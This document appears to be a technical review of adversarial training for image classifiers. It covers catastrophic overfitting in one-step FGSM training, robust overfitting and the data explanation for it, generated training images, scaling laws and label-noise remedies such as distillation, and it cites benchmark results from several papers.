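GradAlign's reliability is also in dispute. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that it collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255. Accuracy under 50 PGD steps was 24.99% at the best checkpoint and 0.00% at the end. The penalty's weight or the training schedule may explain why other results differ, but GradAlign does not seem to prevent collapse reliably at that radius.

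### Random starts and larger noise

Wong, Rice and Kolter's own remedy needed much less computation. It amounts to PGD with a single step of size α, including the random start and the projection. With α = 1.25ε, it raised the largest workable radius on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%.

Wong et al. suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every coordinate of a PGD perturbation to be exactly −ε or ε during training, which removes much of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

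Their own explanation is that random starts make the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. For an image with d coordinates, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

With random starts, ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the perturbation length comes to about 7.1/255 times √d, compared with 8/255 times √d for plain FGSM. The paper therefore tested plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, this reached 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with random starts and 36.35% for full-length FGSM.

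Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but left out the projection, so the perturbation can extend beyond ε. If α equals ε, its root-mean-square length is about 15% greater than plain FGSM's. By the argument about length, this should make collapse more likely, but robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest radius without collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

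N-FGSM, a 2022 method, also omits the clipping and draws the initial noise from a wider range. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it averaged 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The projected random start averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images, so a collapse late in training may not show up in these figures.

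### Varied step sizes

If the loss peaks partway along the attack direction, a shorter step might land closer to the peak. An early method tries fractions of the FGSM perturbation on each image and uses the smallest one that changes the network's prediction. This search needs extra forward passes.

Teymourian and colleagues argue that fixed perturbation sizes encourage collapse, because a network can lower its loss at one distance from the image without lowering it closer in. They call this epsilon overfitting. Their method, SORA, estimates a suitable step from gradients that training computes anyway. With g for the gradient at the randomly started image, p for its signs and g′ for the gradient after the attack, the step is

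$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1 - v}\right), \qquad v \approx \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1},$$

where v is a moving average over earlier batches. (If v reaches 1, the step is simply 2ε.) When the loss is linear, g′ equals g and v is 1. At ε = 8/255, the step stays at its maximum of 16/255 until v drops below about 0.68, and it shrinks to about 5/255 if v reaches zero. SORA then draws a separate step for each colour value of each pixel, uniformly between 0 and α*.

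SORA's biggest gains were on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images. At 8/255, it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 1.90% and plain FGSM 0.42%. SORA used the same settings on every dataset. The other methods used settings from earlier papers, which could have put them at a disadvantage. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for those methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

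The tests of SORA give more support for adjusting the step size than for randomizing it. On PathMNIST, removing the random draw lowered accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack only from 45.56% to 45.35%, whereas removing the computed step size lowered it to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step size almost throughout, so the adjustment did very little.

The cosine between the same gradients, g and g′, can provide early warning of the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues call this cosine PertAlign, and it began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Gradient alignment began to drop at the same batch, but measuring it requires an additional gradient.

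### Local-linearity penalties and a bound on the loss

ELLE, a 2024 method, penalises departures from local linearity with less computation than GradAlign. It was unstable in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, with a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46% and a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three seeds. A standard deviation that large usually means that only some of the runs failed.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, change the loss and leave the attack as it is. They work with the logits, the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. Let z be the logits for the clean image and z′ those for the attacked image. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is at most 1/2 in any direction, so a second-order Taylor expansion gives

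$$\ell(z', y) \le \ell(z, y) + (z' - z)^\top \nabla_z \ell(z, y) + \frac{1}{4}\|z' - z\|_2^2.$$

Training minimises the right-hand side. Its first term is the clean loss, the second penalises logit changes that raise the loss, and the third penalises any large change. Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and an attack changes the logits from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The three terms are 0.13, 0.48 and 2.00, so the bound is 2.60, while the actual loss after the attack is 2.13.

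This is an upper bound on the loss at the perturbation that the attack found. If FGSM misses the worst perturbation, the loss there can exceed the bound. The results are consistent with this limitation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the bound raised N-FGSM's AutoAttack accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% and GradAlign's from 45.75% to 47.33%. With projected random starts, accuracy fell from 43.34% to 38.48%, which You and Lee attribute to poor adversarial examples. The bound increased N-FGSM's training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. The accuracies come from each method's most robust checkpoint, so they do not show whether the bound prevents a later collapse.

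### The collapse as a learned trigger

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a pattern to training images so that the network learns to associate the pattern with a class. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation could contain a pattern that reveals the label. A network that learned to use this pattern would do well against FGSM but have no defence against other attacks.

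To test this, they kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class and added a loss term that discouraged new perturbations from resembling that average. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with random starts ended at 0.00% accuracy under 50 PGD steps without the new term and 21.00% with it. This is good evidence that class-specific patterns matter, although the term might also stabilise training in some other way.

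Other measurements fit the account less well. The perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards, even though a trigger should then make the class identifiable from the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues respond that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation, and they describe the collapse as a weak form of trigger learning.

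Collapsed networks contained a few weights far from their layer's typical magnitude, so the researchers' second remedy was a penalty that grows exponentially with this deviation. With it, all three runs at 16/255 stayed stable, and the random-start network ended at 22.70% accuracy under 50 PGD steps. An ordinary L2 weight penalty did not prevent the collapse. The outliers are similar to those in the four-filter network, where one filter's weights grew much larger than the rest. The learned trigger and the bent loss surface may well be two descriptions of the same change.

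Pan instead describes the collapse as a drift of the weights that barely changes the training loss. When he moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while PGD accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. His remedy resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops more than 8 points below its best. He added this to a method that had collapsed in half its runs and got four successful runs on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack.

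Three of those four runs never triggered a reset. Pan also notes that four successes in four runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset failed to rescue plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifted too. Pan's theory assumes that drift has no persistent direction, so it does not explain the plain FGSM runs in which he measured the drift.

### Which radii remain hard

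The largest radius without collapse on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the method:

| Training method | Largest radius reported without collapse | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 6/255 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| Random start with projection | 8/255 to 9/255 | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli; Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| Random start without projection | 11/255 | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli |
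| Weight-outlier penalty | at least 16/255 | Zhao and colleagues |
| GradAlign | 32/255, but collapse at 16/255 in other runs | Andriushchenko and Flammarion; Zhao and colleagues |

Radii of 10/255 and above remain difficult for the methods that use the least compute. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD training with two steps also collapses, though at larger radii than FGSM training.

Avoiding collapse does not make a network very robust. At a radius of 16/255, the best final AutoAttack accuracy with the weight-outlier penalty was 22.21%. Stopping one-step training before the collapse also leaves the network less robust than training with ten PGD steps. At the same radius, early-stopped training with random starts reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training.

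The safe radius also depends on the data. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with random starts collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM did not. The opposite happens on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

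## The explanation from too little data

A widely held explanation of robust overfitting is that the training sets are too small. On this view, 50,000 photographs are enough to teach a network to recognize a cat, but not to recognize it after every possible change of up to 8/255 per pixel. The network then fits the attacked training images by relying on details that new images don't share, so its robustness falls while its clean accuracy does not.

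Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued for this explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, two years before Rice and colleagues published their measurements. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it fitted the attacked training images completely. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones. (The paper calls the 87% a test error, apparently by mistake.) They also trained networks on random subsets of three datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

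### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues then proved that for some data this difference is unavoidable. They assume two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and examples with d coordinates of the form

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z.$$

Here θ* is an unknown vector of length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, and z is independent standard normal noise. The noise level σ is at most c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c. In high dimensions, the noise in any single coordinate can be much larger than the signal, but a classifier that combines all the coordinates can still identify the class reliably.

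A single labelled example (x, y) is enough to train a linear classifier with good clean accuracy, using the weights w = yx. On a new example, the classifier's margin has a mean of about w·θ*, which is close to d, and a standard deviation of about σ‖w‖₂, or σ²√d. With the largest allowed σ, the mean is 1/c² standard deviations above zero in any dimension. For c = 1/2 that is four standard deviations, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

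Robustness is harder because a max-norm attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The weights from one example carry noise of size σ in every coordinate, and the attacker exploits all of it. ‖w‖₁ is then about 0.8σd, so the attack wipes out the average margin once ε reaches about 1.25/σ, a radius that shrinks as the dimension grows. Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise per coordinate to σ/√n, which gives roughly

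$$\|w\|_1 \lesssim d\left(1 + \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

For ε up to 1/4, the margin survives once n is some constant times ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

For example, when d = 3,072 (the size of a CIFAR-10 image), c = 1/2, and every coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1, the classifier built from one example has a clean error below 0.1% but a robust error of about 19% at ε = 1/4. Averaging ten examples brings the robust error close to zero.

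No other learning method can do much better. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ* at random, with standard normal coordinates, and ask what n examples reveal about it. The best estimate is a vector m whose coordinates have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). As far as anyone with only those n examples can tell, new positive examples scatter around m and new negative ones around −m, with the same spread. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then look identical, and any classifier is wrong half the time. The largest of d normal coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, so this attack works as long as n is below a constant times

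$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}.$$

The lower and upper bounds differ only by a factor of order log d. The attacker in the proof needs the training data but not the classifier, and makes the same change to every example in a class.

This is hard to turn into a prediction about photographs, because √d is only 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and the theorem leaves the constants open. The result also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But rounding each attacked coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, and then one example is enough. A similar thresholding layer considerably reduced the number of images that networks needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

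A bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't include training time. A shortage of data could explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images, but it doesn't by itself explain why Rice and colleagues' networks were more robust halfway through training than at the end, when the training images were the same throughout. To explain the decline, one must also assume that late training mostly fits peculiarities of individual images and that a larger training set would prevent this.

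### Later theory

With very few examples, adversarial training can be worse than no defence at all. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for data in which the first coordinate is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining d − 1 coordinates are pure noise. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, and by too little to flip its sign. There are fewer examples than noise coordinates, and training picks the linear classifier with the largest margin on the attacked examples. Its weights are proportional to

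$$(r - 2\varepsilon,\ 2\gamma u),$$

where u is a direction in the noise coordinates and γ is the margin that the noise alone would provide on the training set. A larger ε in training lowers the weight on the only informative coordinate. When examples are few, γ is large, because random noise happens to separate a small number of points well, and the classifier relies on it.

The formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after adversarial training when d = 1,000, r = 12, there are 50 examples, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the attack has size 4.5. Clarysse and colleagues also found that adversarial training led to higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10, when the attack covered a 2 by 2 patch of the image with a black mask. With larger subsets, adversarial training led to lower robust error. They restrict the claim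 to attacks that remove information about the class, such as masks or motion blur, so it does not directly apply to max-norm attacks at 8/255.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that a larger training set can raise or lower a robust model's clean accuracy, depending on the setting.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect robust generalisation to the law of robustness, a theorem of Bubeck and Sellke according to which fitting noisy data with a smooth function takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. They use the squared loss and assume labels with noise of variance σ² that nobody can predict. A function with Lipschitz constant L and clean training loss R has a robust training loss of at most (√R + Lρ)², where ρ is the attacker's radius. On new data its expected loss is at least σ², so

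$$\text{gap} \ \ge\ \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

With σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the robust loss on new data exceeds the robust training loss by at least 0.0175. With no attacker, the same formula gives a larger minimum gap, 0.03. The bound therefore shows that fitting noise produces a gap, but it does not explain why attacks make the gap worse.

More and colleagues also show that the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits below the noise level must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate as in earlier work without attacks. For functions with a small loss, their bound also depends on the radius. With d = 3,072, a thousandfold increase in n raises n^(1/d) by about 0.2%. Unless the effective dimension of images is far lower than their pixel count, the bound is almost no help in estimating how many photographs a robust network needs.

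### Augmentation and pseudo-labels

The cheapest way to get more training images is to alter the existing ones. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, first removed even the usual random crops and flips, after which robust test accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training. They then went the other way and used AutoAugment, which combines many kinds of random change, together with a new term in the loss. Training makes two altered copies of each image, attacks each copy separately, and penalises any difference between the two predictions. The networks in the first column below had only crops and flips. All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

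| Dataset and network | Adversarial training, best and final | With AutoAugment and consistency term, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.63%, 40.43% | 49.05%, 48.57% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 51.24%, 45.62% | 54.08%, 52.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.38%, 19.85% | 25.52%, 24.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 16.03%, 9.63% | 16.90%, 15.69% |

The method removes more than two thirds of the late decline in every row, but it improves the best checkpoint much less, and hardly at all on CIFAR-100. Most of the benefit comes from the augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the final ResNet-18's accuracy under 100 PGD steps was 44.86% with crops and flips, 55.18% with AutoAugment, and 56.38% once Tack and colleagues added the consistency term. Accuracy fell to 53.11% when the consistency term compared clean copies instead of attacked ones.

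In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found instead that AutoAugment reduced robust accuracy. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, worked better. Combined with a running average of the weights, it raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 54.44% to 57.50%. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) also credits the combination of augmentation and averaging. Tack and colleagues used plain PGD training in their main comparison, while Rebuffi and colleagues used TRADES and averaged the weights, so an augmentation's value seems to depend a lot on the rest of the training setup.

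New photographs helped more. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, the decline disappeared and robust accuracy rose to 63.05%. Rice and colleagues had tested the same number of images, but their results were too noisy to show whether the decline disappeared. Rebuffi and colleagues plot the training curves but give no separate figures for the best and final checkpoints. They measured accuracy against AutoAttack combined with one further attack, so their figures may be slightly lower than AutoAttack alone would give.

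They suggest that augmented images stay too close to the originals. For 10,000 images from each source, they searched the CIFAR-10 training images, the test images and the other images from that source for the closest match. With CutMix, the closest match was a training image 84% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For the pseudo-labelled photographs, the shares were 30% and 29%, so these images covered the area around the test images about as well as the area around the training images.

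### Generated images

A generative model can produce any number of new images. Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks with a million images from each of three generators, all trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Only images from the diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps, prevented robust accuracy from falling late in training. With these images, the Wide ResNet reached 60.73% robust accuracy. Images from the other two generators, BigGAN and VDVAE, added 1.55 and 1.07 points but did not prevent the late decline.

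Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model and varied the number of images. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs at 8/255. The accuracies are under AutoAttack, and the best epoch is the one with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Best | Final | Fall |
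|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 points |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 0.00 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

This is the best evidence for the data explanation. As images are added, the fall shrinks steadily and the best epoch moves towards the end of training. Beyond 500,000 images, stopping early no longer helps. The differences in the last few rows are small, but five repeated runs with a million images had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points.

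The results level off at the end of the table partly because of the length of training. Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images, regardless of how many they have generated, and mix original and generated images in a fixed ratio. A run of 400 epochs therefore uses at most about 16 million generated images, so most of the 50 million were never used. With 20 million generated images, larger batches and 2,400 epochs, the same architecture reached 67.31% at its best checkpoint and 67.30% at the end. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs slightly lowered even the best result.

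The longer run also suggests that repetition alone doesn't cause the overfitting. It used each original photograph about 480 times, while a run without generated images used each one 400 times and lost 9.68 points. Repeating the originals seems to be harmless when training also includes enough other images.

One reason for the levelling-off may be that the network can no longer fit all the training images, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to the network's limited capacity. As the number of generated images grew, accuracy on the attacked training images fell while test accuracy rose. Without generated images, the two differed by nearly 60 points at the end of training. With them, the gap was smaller partly because the network did worse on the training set. A larger network trained with 50 million generated images reached 70.69% under AutoAttack, but Wang and colleagues do not report its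 best and final checkpoints separately.

### New information or smoother training

A generator trained on 50,000 photographs has no other photographs to draw on. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning method, including one that first trains a generator and then trains a classifier on its output. So if the 50,000 images had contained too little information for more than about 55% robust accuracy, no number of generated images could have raised it to 70%. The original images evidently contained enough information, but ordinary adversarial training failed to extract it. The data explanation still holds in a weaker form, in which the training set is too small for the usual training method but not for every method.

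(The generator does bring in some outside knowledge, because researchers chose its architecture and settings after years of work on similar images. That is still a long way from collecting more photographs.)

Very crude images can help too. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports an improvement on CIFAR-10 from images sampled from a normal distribution fitted to each class. These images contain only the averages and correlations of the training pixels, so their benefit must come from the way they change training. Wang and colleagues reached an accuracy of 57.78% with a million poor images, made with five sampling steps instead of twenty. This was about three points above the best checkpoint without generated images.

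But realistic images help much more, since the twenty-step images gave 63.35%. The gain was even larger when the generator was trained on additional photographs. On TinyImageNet, an earlier method without generated images had an accuracy of 21.56% under AutoAttack. Using a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet gave 23.40%, while using a generator trained on ImageNet, the larger collection from which TinyImageNet comes, gave 31.30%. The two generators may also differ in quality, but a gap of almost eight points suggests that TinyImageNet contains too little information.

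Augmentation no longer seems to help once a million good generated images are available. Wang and colleagues tried five methods on CIFAR-10 in addition to the usual crops and flips, including CutMix and AutoAugment, and none improved robust accuracy. We would expect this if augmentation and generated images both make up for the same shortage of training data.

### The largest training sets

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, almost always using each image once, and fitted the test loss with a formula of the form

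$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The loss combines clean and robust performance, as in TRADES. B and E depend on how closely the generated images match real ones, so a better generator both makes each image more useful and lowers the floor. For one of the best generators they estimate a floor of 0.56, and for hypothetical perfect images 0.48. If that is right, unlimited images from an imperfect generator are no substitute for unlimited real ones.

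Bartoldson and colleagues' fits also suggested that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. With about the same training compute as Wang and colleagues' best network, a network less than a third of its size trained on more images reached 71.59%, nearly a percentage point more. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used 500 million training samples, including 300 million different generated images, and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. They do not report both best and final checkpoints for these runs, so the results show how much robustness improves with more data but not whether it still declines late in training.

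Adding generated images brings quickly diminishing returns. In Wang and colleagues' table, the first million raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by about nine points. Raising their record of 70.69% to 73.71% took hundreds of millions of images and a larger compute budget. Even with perfect images, the fitted formula levels off at a robust accuracy of around 90%.

Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix. AutoAttack made the best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to classify the attacked versions themselves. Their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The attack had turned some of the pictures into convincing images of another class. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, and with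 those removed, the network scored 79.49% and the people 96.46%.

Three participants from the team are too few to give a precise human figure. The comparison also favours the network, because only images it had misclassified could be removed. Even so, the network is 17 points behind. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. The exact number means little, because it extrapolates almost eight orders of magnitude beyond the computation used in all their experiments combined. Still, more data of the present kind is unlikely to close the gap at an affordable cost.

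## The explanation from memorised labels and examples

The data explanation works only if late training fits peculiarities of individual images, and several papers from 2021 onwards suggest why it would. An attack makes an image more ambiguous but leaves its label unchanged. To bring the robust loss close to zero on every training image, the network therefore has to memorise labels that the attacked images no longer justify.

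### Labels after an attack

The usual training label is one-hot, which means that one class has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. Suppose there are three classes, and an attack changes the true class probabilities of a training image like this:

| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities before the attack | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| True probabilities after the attack | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
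| Training label in both cases | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A network that gives the attacked image its true probabilities has a cross-entropy loss of −log 0.70, or 0.36. If it raises the probability of cat to 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the other classes, the loss drops to 0.01, so training favours the overconfident answer. If labels were drawn from the true probabilities, the overconfident answer would have an average loss of 1.60, compared with 0.75 for the true probabilities.

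Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the classifier memorising one-hot labels. They argue that these labels require too much confidence on some attacked images, especially those that were near a decision boundary before the attack. They don't claim that the labels in the dataset are wrong.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat the mismatch as label noise. If each of 100 images has a 95% probability of the label cat, 4% of dog and 1% of bird, about 95 are labelled cat, 4 dog and 1 bird. When an attack changes those probabilities to 70%, 25% and 5% but the labels stay the same, at least 25 of them are wrong. As a fraction of the images, this minimum is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, called the total variation distance.

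This argument has a gap, because test images also keep their labels when attacked. A network that classified every attacked cat as a cat would be scored as correct, even if the images looked like dogs. The labels are harmful only if attacked dogs and attacked cats look so similar that no general rule separates them and the network has to memorise the labels of individual training images. This does happen to some extent, since Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that people took for another class.

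### Training on random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues tested how much a network can memorise under attack by replacing every CIFAR-10 label with a random class and training a Wide ResNet at a radius of 8/255. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. Plain PGD training failed to converge, although both methods fit the true labels almost perfectly. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the radius or the number of attack steps did not make PGD training converge.

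They attribute the difference to the separate clean loss in TRADES. For roughly the first 25 epochs, accuracy rose on clean training images but not on attacked ones, so the network memorised the clean images before it extended those answers to their surroundings. PGD training has no such easier task to begin with, and its gradients are less stable. Write J for the robust loss on one image and ℓ for the clean loss, and suppose that moving the image by a distance r changes the gradient of ℓ with respect to the weights by at most Kr. Then for any two settings of the weights,

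$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla \ell(\theta_1) - \nabla \ell(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K.$$

The last term doesn't shrink as the two weight settings get closer, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to the other side of the perturbation set. The upper bound allows the gradient to jump but doesn't prove that it does. Dong, Xu and colleagues also measured abrupt changes in the gradient near the start of training. When they started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the robust loss, PGD training fitted the random labels too, so the network evidently had enough capacity to fit them.

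This shows that networks can memorise attacked images, but not that they do so when the labels are correct. The paper's evidence for memorisation with correct labels is less direct. Two networks trained from different random seeds ranked the training images by robust loss in nearly the same order, with a Kendall rank coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means identical order. Which images are hard therefore depends on the dataset rather than on one training run. These images could be hard because their labels are too confident or because they are unusual photographs.

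### Label noise and the radius

If inherited labels cause robust overfitting, a stronger attacker should make it worse. Dong, Liu and Shang prove that the share of wrong labels is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1 - q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M,$$

minus a small term for the finite sample. Here q is the average true probability of the assigned labels on clean images, L limits how fast that probability changes with the image, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvatures within the radius. At small ε the first term dominates, so the guaranteed noise grows with ε, and it grows faster when the clean images are ambiguous and q is low. This matches the measurements of Wei and colleagues up to 8/255, where robust accuracy declined more at larger radii.

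The bound peaks at ε = (1 − q)σ_m/(Lσ_M) and then falls, so it is not very informative for large radii. It also assumes that the true-class probability curves upwards in every direction around every image. Nobody knows the true class probabilities for photographs well enough to check this assumption.

The experiments are more persuasive. Dong, Liu and Shang took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacked them once using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the results in the ordinary way. At an attack radius of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted, even though no attack ran during its training. It did not overfit when trained on the clean images, or on images with Gaussian noise of size 80/255, a level chosen to give a similar test error. Overfitting therefore does not require an attack that adapts to the network. But besides differing from Gaussian noise in their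 effect on the true label, adversarial perturbations contain patterns that networks associate with particular classes, and these patterns could also contribute to the overfitting.

In ordinary training, noisy labels can make test error fall, rise and then fall again over time. Dong, Liu and Shang looked for the second fall by training far longer than usual at a fixed learning rate. The robust test error of a Wide ResNet with width factor 5 fell again after 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network overfitted without recovering, and a small one never overfitted. They conclude that robust overfitting is an early stage of double descent, whereas Rice and colleagues had considered the two separate. The runs also show that robust error can rise without any drop in the learning rate.

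### Temporal ensembling and self-distillation

If one-hot labels are too confident, the obvious remedy is to soften them. Temporal ensembling takes the softer label from the network's own earlier answers. Dong, Xu and colleagues add it to PGD training as follows:

1. Keep a running average of the network's predictions for each clean training image. Each epoch, multiply the old average by 0.9 and add 0.1 times the new prediction.
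2. Rescale the average so that its probabilities sum to 1.
3. Attack the image and compute the usual cross-entropy loss with the one-hot label.
4. Add a penalty of w times the squared distance between the prediction on the attacked image and the rescaled average. The weight w rises gradually to 30.

Suppose the average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the network's prediction on the attacked image moves from that average to (0.9, 0.08, 0.02). The cross-entropy loss would fall by 0.41, but the penalty at full weight would rise from zero to 4.3. The network can still become confident about an image if it does so early or slowly.

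They compared this with other remedies on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | Best | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with one-hot labels | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 points |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 |
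| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |

Label smoothing moves the same small amount of probability to the other classes for every image and removes only about a fifth of the decline. Self-adaptive training, which mixes the network's own predictions into the labels, removes nearly all of it. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from fitting the labels to each image, rather than from lower confidence in general. Co-teaching, in which two networks choose training examples for each other, does not change the labels but discards suspicious examples.

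Dong, Xu and colleagues conclude that temporal ensembling is more robust than the alternatives. This is true of the best checkpoints, but self-adaptive training and distillation are slightly more robust under AutoAttack at the end of training.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation both have the same architecture. The version of Dong, Liu and Shang works like this:

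1. Train a teacher with ordinary adversarial training and freeze its weights.
2. Attack each training image against the current student.
3. Run the teacher on the attacked image, divide its logits by a temperature T, and convert them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes them less extreme.
4. Mix these probabilities with the one-hot label, using a weight λ for the teacher and 1 − λ for the label.
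5. Train the student on the attacked image with this mixture as its label.

For example, let the teacher's logits for cat, dog and bird be 2, 1 and −1. An earlier distillation method used T = 2 and λ = 0.5, which gives the label (0.77, 0.17, 0.06). Dong, Liu and Shang instead choose T and λ to minimise the loss on attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10 this gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8, and the label becomes (0.69, 0.25, 0.06). These are the AutoAttack accuracies at the best and final checkpoints:

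| Dataset | One-hot labels | Distillation, fixed settings | Distillation, calibrated settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35%, 41.42% | 48.76%, 46.33% | 49.05%, 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79%, 19.75% | 25.77%, 23.58% | 26.36%, 26.24% |
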